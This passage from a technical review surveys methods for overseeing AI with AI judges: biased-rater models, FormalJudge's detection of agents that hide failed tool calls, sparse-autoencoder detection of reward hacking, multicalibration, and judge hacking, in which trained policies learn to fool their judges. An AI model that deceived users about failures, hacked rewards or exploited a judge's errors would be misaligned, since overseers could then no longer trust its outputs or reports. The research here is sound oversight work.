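The overseers caught about 99% or more of the errors at every level of detail in the traces, but they rejected more correct recommendations when the traces were elaborate. When the reviews carried no names, the most elaborate trace raised Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate from 58% to 96%, and the rates of the two other open-weight models by 21 and 22 points. The rates of two Claude Opus models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Across all five models, *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58 and *d*′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the traces made overseers stricter but no less able.

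The claim about ability is fragile because *z* changes very steeply as the detection rate nears 100%. The overseers missed about four of roughly 285 errors without names or traces, and none with the most elaborate trace. If they had missed four in both conditions, *d*′ would have fallen to about 1.9. The rise in false alarms does not depend on those four verdicts.

The study also tested an explanation for the false alarms. In about 60% of them, the overseer wrote that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this objection, and at the highest level of detail it cut Qwen's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Someone who knew only the error rate could have seen that Qwen rejected too much good work, but would not have known to add names to the reviews.

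The overseers' stated reasons were only partly right, however. When names were missing, overseers raised 592 false alarms and cited the missing names in about 355 of them, but adding the names removed only 250. Meanwhile, rejections because no review positively confirmed some requirement rose from about 65 to about 164, so overseers apparently rejected some of the same recommendations for a new reason. More detailed traces still produced more false alarms, with Qwen's rate rising from 25% to 65%, and nobody has yet fully explained why. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

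### Models of biased raters

Signal detection theory describes how strict a judge is but not which answers it will favour. Models of biased raters try to do that too. Engineers who train a reward model on human preferences usually assume that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])),

where *r* is the value of each answer to the rater and β measures rationality. At β = 0 the rater tosses a coin, and as β grows the rater picks the better answer more reliably. Engineers normally use one β for everybody. Raters in this model make most of their mistakes on close calls, and they never prefer the worse answer more than half the time.

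Real raters sometimes err in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when raters' working conditions bias them all the same way, the reward model will probably learn that bias as if it were a preference.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) propose a separate β for each comparison. A language model reads the question and the answer the rater chose, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

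β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*))),

which is close to 1 for choices that look sound and close to 0 for suspicious ones. The threshold θ and the steepness *k* come from tuning on a validation set. Because *D* depends on the chosen answer, a rater who avoids a common trap still counts fully. If three raters fall for the trap and one does not, the reward model will side with the one as long as that rater's β is more than three times the others'.

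Horter and colleagues tried this on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to trigger cognitive biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral 7B answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with a varying β. Even when the raters made five biased choices for every sound one, accuracy with the varying β was 53.5%.

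The benefit depended on whether the language model could recognise the bias. The method beat the fixed β by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy. For some biases the detector's scores were reversed, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and correct these, which is itself an aggregate correction. The experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work with human raters, whose answers divide less neatly into biased and unbiased.

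### Breaking a judgment into facts

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, blame many of a judge's mistakes on having to keep track of several requirements at once. They argue that language models answer narrow factual questions reliably but often combine the answers badly. In their system, FormalJudge, a language model therefore only finds the facts and writes down the rules, and a solver combines them.

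Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must begin on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but it books the hotel from 15 March and a flight that lands on 16 March. A judge reading the whole record might overlook this one-day mismatch. FormalJudge first breaks the request into separate requirements. It then extracts the facts it needs, reading prices and dates directly from the agent's records where it can and using the language model for the rest. Next it writes the requirements as rules in Dafny, a programming language for proving things about programs, and Z3, an automatic solver, checks whether the facts satisfy every rule. The budget rule holds but the date rule fails, so the final verdict is that the agent broke the user's instructions.

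The main test of weak oversight involved deception. Agents had to read a file and report on it, but in half the runs the researchers broke the file-reading tools or substituted an irrelevant file. FormalJudge used 15 yes-or-no questions about each run and combined the answers using five rules. The simplest rule classifies a run as deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantive answer anyway without telling the user about the problem. In one run, an agent that could not open a briefing document still wrote a detailed memo about its contents. An ordinary judge classified the run as honest, apparently because the memo was well written, while FormalJudge classified it as deceptive.

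Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges, making 16 pairs. Each agent size had 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs. Ordinary language-model judges were 78–85% accurate on the smallest agent but 62–71% accurate on the largest, while FormalJudge stayed between 91% and 96%. With FormalJudge, even the smallest judge was more than 90% accurate on the largest agent. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad cases, increasing its accuracy from 65% to 92% raises Youden's *J* from 0.30 to 0.84.

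Part of this success comes from how the researchers labelled the runs. They expected a run to be deceptive if they had sabotaged the tools and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem, which is nearly FormalJudge's simplest rule. They could write good rules because they had caused the failure themselves. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, FormalJudge improved on an ordinary judge by 24 to 31 percentage points on deception, and by 5 to 23 points on two other benchmarks that cover a wider range of failures. Language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, labelled those two benchmarks, so the scores there measure agreement with those models' verdicts.

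The solver guarantees only the last step, from the facts to the verdict. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors arise when the language model breaks the request into the wrong requirements or extracts a fact incorrectly. If a rule needs three facts and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 86% of the time, and Z3 will prove the wrong verdict from a wrong fact. A deceptive run that fits none of the five rules passes. The model also extracts some of the facts from the agent's text, so an agent could try to mislead it there. Once the facts are settled, an ordinary program could apply the same five rules and get the same answer, so the 15 questions, which reflect the researchers' understanding of this kind of deception, probably matter more than the formal proof.

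A verdict that names the broken rule can also help an agent correct its mistakes. After three rounds of feedback from FormalJudge, Claude Opus 4.5's score on a safety benchmark rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. Feedback from a judge that reasoned step by step in ordinary language raised the score to 85.5%.

### Reading a reward model's internals

A reward model turns a question and an answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The individual numbers seldom mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild *h* from a few features, which it picks from a large dictionary:

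*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + constant.

Here *d*ᵢ is the pattern of numbers that makes up feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, which is zero for nearly all features in any one answer. Since the score is a weighted sum of *h*, it splits in the same way:

score ≈ *f*₁ω₁ + *f*₂ω₂ + … + constant,

where ωᵢ is the amount that one unit of feature *i* adds to the score. If people can work out what the features represent, they can read the score as a list of reasons, and can change ωᵢ when a reason is bad.

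In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, SARM, that computes its score directly from such features. The version based on Llama-3 8B uses 192 of about 65,000 features to score each answer. GPT-4o labels the features by reading passages that activate them. For example, a feature labelled as harmful advice has a negative weight, and one labelled as ethical considerations has a positive weight. Making the score readable did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model with more parameters.

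The evidence for the labels is thin. It consists mostly of sample passages, and some fit their labels badly. One of the three passages for the ethics feature merely invites the user to ask more questions. A stricter test would be to give people only the label and have them predict which new passages activate the feature.

To test editing, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with preferred answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly moved for other answers, including bad answers to the same questions. The edit could only affect answers in which the feature was active, so this mainly shows that the feature was active mostly in good answers to safety questions. The researchers did not train a policy on the edited scores, so we don't know whether its behaviour would have changed too.

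Beigi and colleagues did train policies. Their method, IR³, works without access to the original reward model. It collects answers from a language model before and after training, then trains a new network to pick the one "after" answer out of a group of five. To do this well, the network has to score answers by whatever the training rewarded. In tests where the researchers knew the real reward, its rank correlation with the network's score was between 0.81 and 0.89. A sparse autoencoder then splits the network's score into features. IR³ flags those that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual to known examples of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing the task well.

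The flagged features distinguished hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the original score and simple rules such as length. Training the policies further with a penalty on the flagged features cut the gap between the reward used in training and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41 in one test. In another, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. This is the best evidence here that editing identified features changes behaviour as intended.

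It gives less evidence about whether the labels are right. GPT-4o described the features behind padded answers as verbosity, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding, but it read only passages from hacked answers, so it might have described many features this way. IR³ also needs 100 to 500 examples of a hack, so somebody must already have noticed the hack. The competing methods did not use these examples, so the comparison does not separate the value of readable features from the value of the examples.

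The results in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) are a reason to test such explanations by intervention. Nadaf calculated how much each of 64 internal components contributed to the score in two reward models, then replaced each component's output on a preferred answer with its output on a rejected one and measured how the score changed. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects, and the average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one example, the last layer had the largest contribution, at 5.6 points, but the first layer had the largest effect, at 30.3 points, because every later layer builds on it.

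Each correlation came from a single pair of answers, so the exact figures mean little. The result matters more for explanations that credit components earlier in a network than it does for SARM. SARM has no layers between its features and its score, so changing a weight has exactly the calculated effect. SARM has not been tested by editing a reward model and then training a policy on it, and Nadaf lists this test among the experiments still to run.

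### When the model of the rater is wrong

A wrong model of a rater can do more harm than a crude one, because it can lead a developer to draw strong conclusions from weak evidence. Suppose a developer knows that one of two answers is better by one unit but not which, and a rater picks B. If the developer assumes a rationality of β = 5, the odds that B is better are *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1. With β = 1, they are only about 2.7 to 1. If the rater made a mistake, a developer who assumed β = 5 will be almost certain of a false conclusion, whereas a few more ratings would correct one who assumed β = 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* that overestimating people's rationality can have "dire effects" on what a system learns about their preferences.

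This worry comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid wrong assumptions by having a neural network learn how a person plans. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but it required replacing an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one that the network could learn. The loss from the approximation was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. They recommended combining flexible learning with knowledge of specific human biases.

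Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person has to be to infer that person's reward. They proved that even a tiny error of the worst possible kind in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people should give better results.

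Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure those errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they object that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's measure, the numerical distance between two reward functions, can be misleading. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are numerically close but encourage opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but may encourage the same behaviour.

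These results may overstate the danger for AI judges. Inverse reinforcement learning interprets whole sequences of actions, so a wrong assumption about how far ahead someone plans can change the interpretation of every step. A verdict on a single answer requires less interpretation. But even a method that doesn't model the rater has to assume something about how verdicts relate to the truth. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites proofs that if this relation could be anything, every fixed method would do badly in some case.

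Researchers have also tried to fit the model of the rater to data. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β separately for each kind of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and found that this improved learning even when people's errors were systematic. A crude model can therefore help a lot if its parameter is measured. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes methods that learn how people behave from tasks where the true reward is known, much as we can learn how a judge behaves from a calibration set.

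In Horter and colleagues' experiment, the detector did no harm compared with a fixed β where it was no better than guessing. A detector that was consistently backwards would have given the most weight to the most biased raters, and finding out where that was happening required labelled examples of each bias.

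## Whether a correction can reach failures nobody has named

Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and always reports 70% confidence in its choice. It is right 60% of the time when it chooses the longer answer and 80% of the time when it chooses the shorter one. If it makes both choices equally often, its confidence is calibrated overall, because it is right 70% of the time. But it is ten points overconfident when it picks the longer answer and ten points underconfident when it picks the shorter one. Correcting for the average error would change nothing, because the average error is zero. Someone who suspected that length affected the judge's accuracy would find the problem by splitting the cases according to which answer it chose, but a statistical method might find the same split without anyone suspecting length.

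Errors do cancel like this in practice. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studies a predictor of whether a small model's answers are correct, after calibrating it separately for each topic. On computer-security questions where the predictor's confidence was 70–80%, its average confidence (76.1%) was close to the model's accuracy (74.7%). But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the others, and the predictor's confidence was about the same for both groups.

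### Calibration within every group

Multicalibration requires confidence to match the facts within each of many groups. Among the cases in a group that receive 70% confidence, about 70% should turn out right, and likewise for every other group and confidence level. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to make predictions fairer. A lender could be calibrated on a poor community by giving every member the community's average chance of repaying, which would hurt those sure to repay. The groups may overlap, but they cannot include every possible set of cases, because the predictor would then have to be perfect. The paper therefore covers only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out.

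A case's residual is its outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the judge's confidence. On each pass, the procedure averages the residuals in the calibration set for each group and confidence level. Where an average is far from zero, it shifts the confidence of those cases by that amount, then checks all the groups again.

Suppose that position matters as well as length in the opening example, and that the four combinations below are equally common. The only groups listed are "longer", "shorter", "shown first" and "shown second", which describe the answer the judge chose.

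| | Longer, first | Longer, second | Shorter, first | Shorter, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True accuracy** | 50% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| **Confidence at the start** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **After correcting for length** | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| **After correcting for position at the 60% level** | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| **After correcting for position at the 80% level** | 50% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

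The confidence ends up right for all four combinations, although nobody listed any combination as a group. Each correction also lowers the mean squared error by the share of cases it changes times the square of the shift. This error cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end if it skips averages close to zero.

However, somebody still has to supply the list. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, and used the answers to form groups. Adding these groups to the topic groups lowered the squared error by 4.5–15.0% on four question datasets. They also proved that adding groups can help only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing ones hide.

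### Searching for the groups

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) searches for the groups instead of taking a list of them. The user supplies features of each case, and the method fits decision trees that predict where the current confidence is wrong. A tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about their features, so each of its endpoints is a group. The current confidence is also a feature, which lets the trees find errors that occur only at some confidence levels. The method corrects the confidence and repeats the process until results on held-out cases stop improving. If the first round makes those results worse, the method leaves the predictor unchanged. Meta uses the method in hundreds of models.

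*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, applies this search to language-model judges. Its method, CaLLM, starts with the judge's stated confidence that the first of two answers is better. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. It then runs MCGrad on these numbers and the judge's confidence, using human preferences as the truth and no explicit inputs for length, position or model family.

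The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in any group, including groups nobody has thought of. Take the cases where the corrected confidence falls in some band. Let *P* be the share of all cases in that band, and *P*g the share that are in both the band and the group. Then the average error in the group is at most

[*c* + *P*(λφ + χψ)] / *P*g.

The search can only use groups it can define from the representation, meaning the numbers it receives. The proof therefore compares the real group with a stand-in that the search can define from those numbers.

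- *c* is the error that calibration leaves in the stand-in group, because the procedure stops before every average is exactly zero.
- λφ covers what the representation fails to capture. λ is the size of the judge's error that one cannot predict from the representation, and φ is the equivalent for membership of the group.
- χψ covers how well the stand-in approximates the group. ψ is the gap between the stand-in and the best guess at membership from the representation, and χ limits how much systematic error is still visible there after correction.

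The products λφ and χψ are each small if either factor is small. Suppose a judge overrates medical advice that sounds confident, and nobody has noticed. If the pattern of errors shows in the representation, the trees can find and remove it, which makes λ and χ small. Little error is then left to add up in any group, even if nobody could tell from the representation which answers were medical advice.

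The λφ term cannot be removed in general. Suppose the representation in the opening example contained no information about length. The judge is always off by ten points in one direction or the other, so λ is 0.1. For a group containing half the cases, φ is 0.5. With *P* = 1, *P*g = 0.5 and the other terms at zero, the limit is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5, or ten points, which equals the judge's bias. No correction could do better, because a judge that overrates longer answers and one that overrates shorter answers would look identical in this representation. The paper proves the general result with a similar example.

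The developer can solve this by supplying the group's label. If they add a column that records which answer is longer, membership is known exactly, so φ and ψ are zero and only *c*/*P*g remains. This takes less knowledge than a full failure-mode model. The developer has to suspect that length matters but doesn't have to know why, and the labelled cases show in which direction it matters.

### Results on five benchmarks

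The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. They used four fifths of each benchmark for calibration and the remaining fifth for testing, rotating which fifth was held out. The error measure sorts a group's cases by confidence and finds the range of confidence values with the largest total residual. The tables give the worst group's error on a relative scale, where zero is perfect. "Overall calibration" is Platt scaling, which adjusts every confidence value by the same curve.

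| Benchmark | Comparisons | Length error, raw judge | Overall calibration | CaLLM | CaLLM with bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

CaLLM removed most of the length error on the two largest benchmarks without length labels, and adding those labels removed nearly half of the rest. In 11 of 14 comparisons across length, position and model family, it did better than the raw judge and four methods designed for particular biases. Adding labels reduced the error in all 14, but hardly at all for model family, which the trees could already identify from the representation about 98% of the time.

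Labels help more when the representation is poor. Replacing the judge's own embeddings with those of a much smaller model raised CaLLM's length error on PKU from 5.6 to 7.4, but with labels the error was 2.4.

The position results on PKU seem to confirm the theory. CaLLM cut the position error from 12.3 to 2.8 even though the trees could not detect the order of the answers from the representation, and using labels only reduced the error to 2.6. However, overall calibration had already cut it to 5.3, so much of the error was probably general overconfidence that had little to do with position.

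For unnamed groups, the researchers used embeddings of the prompts and answers to divide the cases into 1,000 groups.

| Benchmark | Unnamed-group error, raw judge | CaLLM | Accuracy, raw judge | Overall calibration | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 12.3 | 3.9 | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| ArenaExpl | 16.1 | 3.3 | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| PPE | 15.0 | 7.2 | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 13.8 | 8.0 | 86% | 88% | 93% |
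| MT-Bench | 21.7 | 18.8 | 79% | 80% | 81% |

CaLLM reduced error by a median of about 52%, compared with 25% for the best competing method. But the unnamed groups come from the same kind of embeddings that CaLLM uses, so the test covers only unnamed failures that show up in those embeddings. General overconfidence may also explain part of the improvement. On ArenaExpl, the raw judge had the same error, 16.1, for position, model family and the unnamed groups, and the paper does not compare CaLLM with overall calibration on the unnamed groups.

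CaLLM also changes verdicts, which raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average. If a judge is 55% confident in a kind of choice that is right only 45% of the time, CaLLM reverses those verdicts. The paper proves that, under perfect multicalibration, such reversals raise accuracy on average. Overall calibration can also reverse wrong verdicts, but it has to treat all cases with the same confidence alike, and it was less accurate than CaLLM on all five benchmarks. However, CaLLM had about 59,000 human preferences to learn from on PKU, so its trees may partly have learned to judge the answers directly. The experiments did not include a model trained on the same preferences without the judge, which would have shown how much the judge contributed.

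### A dispute of degree

These results make the dispute largely one of degree. An overall correction treats all cases as one group. Measuring error rates separately for short and long answers, as Lee and colleagues suggest, uses two groups, and CaLLM uses as many as its trees can find. Even CaLLM relies on a guess about where the errors are, since it subtracts the embeddings because most known biases concern how two answers differ. In the experiments, the error for length on PKU was 5.6 when the bias was not named and 2.8 when it was.

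Naming biases is also getting easier. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to look for judge biases that nobody has listed, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases in a reward model from 50 pairs of answers. A developer could add biases found this way to CaLLM as extra columns. Sometimes, though, no single bias may be large enough to name. In a study of debate judges, discussed later, the pooled effect was clear but the individual biases were not.

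### The cost in labels

CaLLM improved least on MT-Bench, where it had fewer than 600 comparisons for calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that reducing multicalibration error to ε takes roughly 1/ε³ labels, compared with 1/ε² for overall calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many labels, rather than four times as many.

The number of groups matters much less because it enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that factor. With a few fixed groups, the lower 1/ε² rate applies because one can measure every combination of groups separately. Three groups have at most 8 combinations, but twenty can have more than a million.

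Searching for groups can take more labels than checking a list of them. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proved that an efficient search can need about *d*/ε³ labels, where *d* measures how varied the possible groups are. A method with unlimited computing power could check every group and would need about 1/ε³ + *d*/ε². If ε is 0.1 and *d* is 100, the search needs roughly ten times as many labels, ignoring constants. Okoroafor also showed that measuring the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor can be computationally harder than building a multicalibrated one, which is a problem for outside auditors.

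When a group contains very few cases at a given confidence level, the procedure may fit noise. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) found that a weaker requirement can protect groups better when data are limited. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibration gave better results within groups than setting data aside for multicalibration.

Rare failures are the hardest to find, because ε weights each group's error by the group's size. A ten-point error in 1% of cases adds only 0.001 to the total. CaLLM's guarantee has the same weakness, since it divides by *P*g. Naming a suspected failure can reduce the number of labels needed to measure it. Measuring accuracy to within five points takes about 400 labelled cases. If the failure affects a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the total, a random sample would need about 40,000 labels to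 include 400 of them, while a developer who can pick out these answers in advance needs only 400 labels.

### When the mix of cases changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set, although multicalibration can tolerate some changes. If the judge in the opening example starts choosing the longer answer 90% of the time, its accuracy falls to 62%, and its original 70% confidence is eight points too high. The multicalibrated version, which reports 60% for longer choices and 80% for shorter ones, is still calibrated. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the general condition that the groups must be able to express how the mix of cases has changed.

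That protection fails if the judge's accuracy changes within a group. If longer answers begin to contain subtler mistakes and the judge is then right about only half of those answers, the corrected confidence of 60% will be ten points too high until someone collects new labels. Training a policy against the judge can cause such a change.

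## Whether a calibrated judge stays calibrated when a model is trained against it

A correction describes the judge's errors on the answers that people labelled. Training a policy against the judge changes the answers by making those the judge scores highly more common. The answers the policy gives after training (the policy-induced distribution) can therefore differ from the fixed collection of cases on which the developer tested the judge (the audit distribution). The worst outcome is judge hacking, where the policy learns to get higher scores from the judge without doing the task better.

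### Why training favours a judge's errors

Developers often train a policy to earn a high average reward while penalising it for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. A large β means a weak penalty, and so strong pressure to raise the reward. (This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter in models of biased raters.) If training finds the best policy under this trade-off, the result is an exponential tilt of the original model:

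new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward).

If one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies its frequency relative to the other by *e*^β. Only differences in reward matter, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show how training against a judge can amplify its rare errors. Suppose 99% of a model's outputs are good, with a true value of 0, and 1% are bad, with a true value of −1. The judge scores the good outputs correctly but gives the bad ones +1. Its average error is only 0.02, so it would look excellent in a test on random outputs. With β = 10, training multiplies the weight of the bad outputs by *e*^10, or about 22,000. Their weight rises from 0.01 to about 220, compared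 with 0.99 for the good outputs, so about 99.6% of the trained model's outputs are bad.

Stronger optimization pressure would raise the share of the trained model's outputs that are bad, from 2.7% at β = 1 to 60% at β = 5. Subtracting the average error of 0.02 from every score would not change this share at any β. A random sample of 200 outputs taken before training would contain about two bad ones on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none.

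### Judge hacking in an experiment

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and developers sometimes leave out the KL penalty and stop early instead. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang trained them against eight judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of policy and judge, for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty.

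Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no answer key, and had to assess whether the final answer was correct. Wang converted each judge's preference for "Yes" over "No" into a probability using two parameters, fitted to labelled answers from the policies at step 0, before this training began, and then kept fixed. For each combination, Wang also set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct step-0 answers, and tracked the share of wrong answers that passed it. The table shows the results for the smaller policy.

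| Judge | False positive rate at step 0 | False positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (33% at step 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |

Average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 combinations. But the judges accepted more of the policies' answers over time in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance rates. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers at the start and 91% at the end, while the policy's accuracy fell by eight points.

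Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but got a total of 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge gave this answer a calibrated 0.82 probability of being correct.

Wang also trained both policies on the answer key. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so training could have improved it more than it did under the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may be due to the short training run. The short run does not explain its large losses under the weaker judges, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% when it trained on the answer key.

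How quickly and thoroughly a policy fools its judge could depend on the gap in ability between them, in which case judges would have to keep pace with policies, or on the judge's own quality. One comparison counts against the gap. The smaller policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7B judge, although the 3B judge had the greater advantage over its policy. Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones at step 0 ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30.

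However, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Wang defined the gap as the judge's quality minus the policy's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's quality minus one of two constants, so the gap and the judge's quality are closely correlated. With only 12 combinations, the difference between how well each predicts the outcome could be chance. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5%, compared with 61%). The results therefore provide little evidence about judges much weaker than their policies, which is the most important case for scalable oversight.

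Wang held back three of the eight judges, the two OLMo-2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, to test whether measurements taken before training could predict how deeply each would be fooled. Sorting the three by how well they ranked answers gave the right order, but a random guess would do so one time in six.

Something similar happens on open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against small judges that gave verdicts without reasoning earned rising rewards, while their scores from a much larger judge fell very low. Judges that reasoned first were harder to exploit, but the policies trained against them also got worse as training continued.

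### What happens to an old correction

Wang's figures show what would happen if a developer measured the judge's error rates at step 0 and kept using them. This example uses the smaller policy and the 3B Qwen judge, and assumes that the policy's true accuracy stays at 30% and that the judge keeps accepting 80% of correct answers. Wang set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% at step 0, but applying that rate to later steps is an assumption.

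| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% | 24% |
| Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 0.70 × 0.265 ≈ 19% | 0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 60% |
| Total accepted | 43% | 84% |
| Rogan-Gladen estimate with the old error rates | 30% | 108% |
| PPI estimate with the old average error | 30% | 72% |

A developer who saw an accuracy of 108% would know that something was wrong. The PPI estimate of 72% is more dangerous because it is believable. Rogan-Gladen can also give a believable wrong answer. For the 7B Qwen judge, whose false positive rate rose from 16.1% to 47%, it gives an accuracy of 64%, more than twice the true figure.

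New labels would correct the estimate but would not make the judge more accurate. After training, the 3B judge's sensitivity would be 0.80 and its specificity 0.14, so Youden's *J* would be −0.06, and the judge would accept wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Its sensitivity may also have risen during training, but even if it accepted every correct answer, *J* would be only 0.14. PPI++ would therefore rely almost entirely on the human labels.

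### Choosing which answers to label

Defenders of statistical correction can reply that the developer should have labelled different answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues develop this reply furthest. They ask which answers a developer should label, given a limited number of labels, before correcting the judge and training a policy on it.

Let *h* be the true reward, *r* the corrected one, and ρ the distribution from which the developer draws answers to label. The regret is how much worse a policy trained on *r* does than one trained on *h*, where both are scored by the true reward minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved that

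regret ≤ (β/2) × *C* × Var(*h* − *r*).

The last term is the variance of the remaining error among answers drawn from ρ. The coverage factor *C* is the largest ratio of how often a trained policy would give an answer to how often that answer appears in ρ. The maximum is taken over all answers and over policies trained on *r*, on *h*, or on any mixture of the two.

In the example with 1% bad outputs, suppose the developer labels the original model's outputs, finds no errors by chance and leaves the judge unchanged. Training makes bad outputs about 100 times as common, so *C* is about 100. The variance is only 0.04, but the bound is 5 × 100 × 0.04 = 20. The actual regret is about 1.5, so the bound is loose, but it is large because the developer sampled too few of the answers that training would favour.

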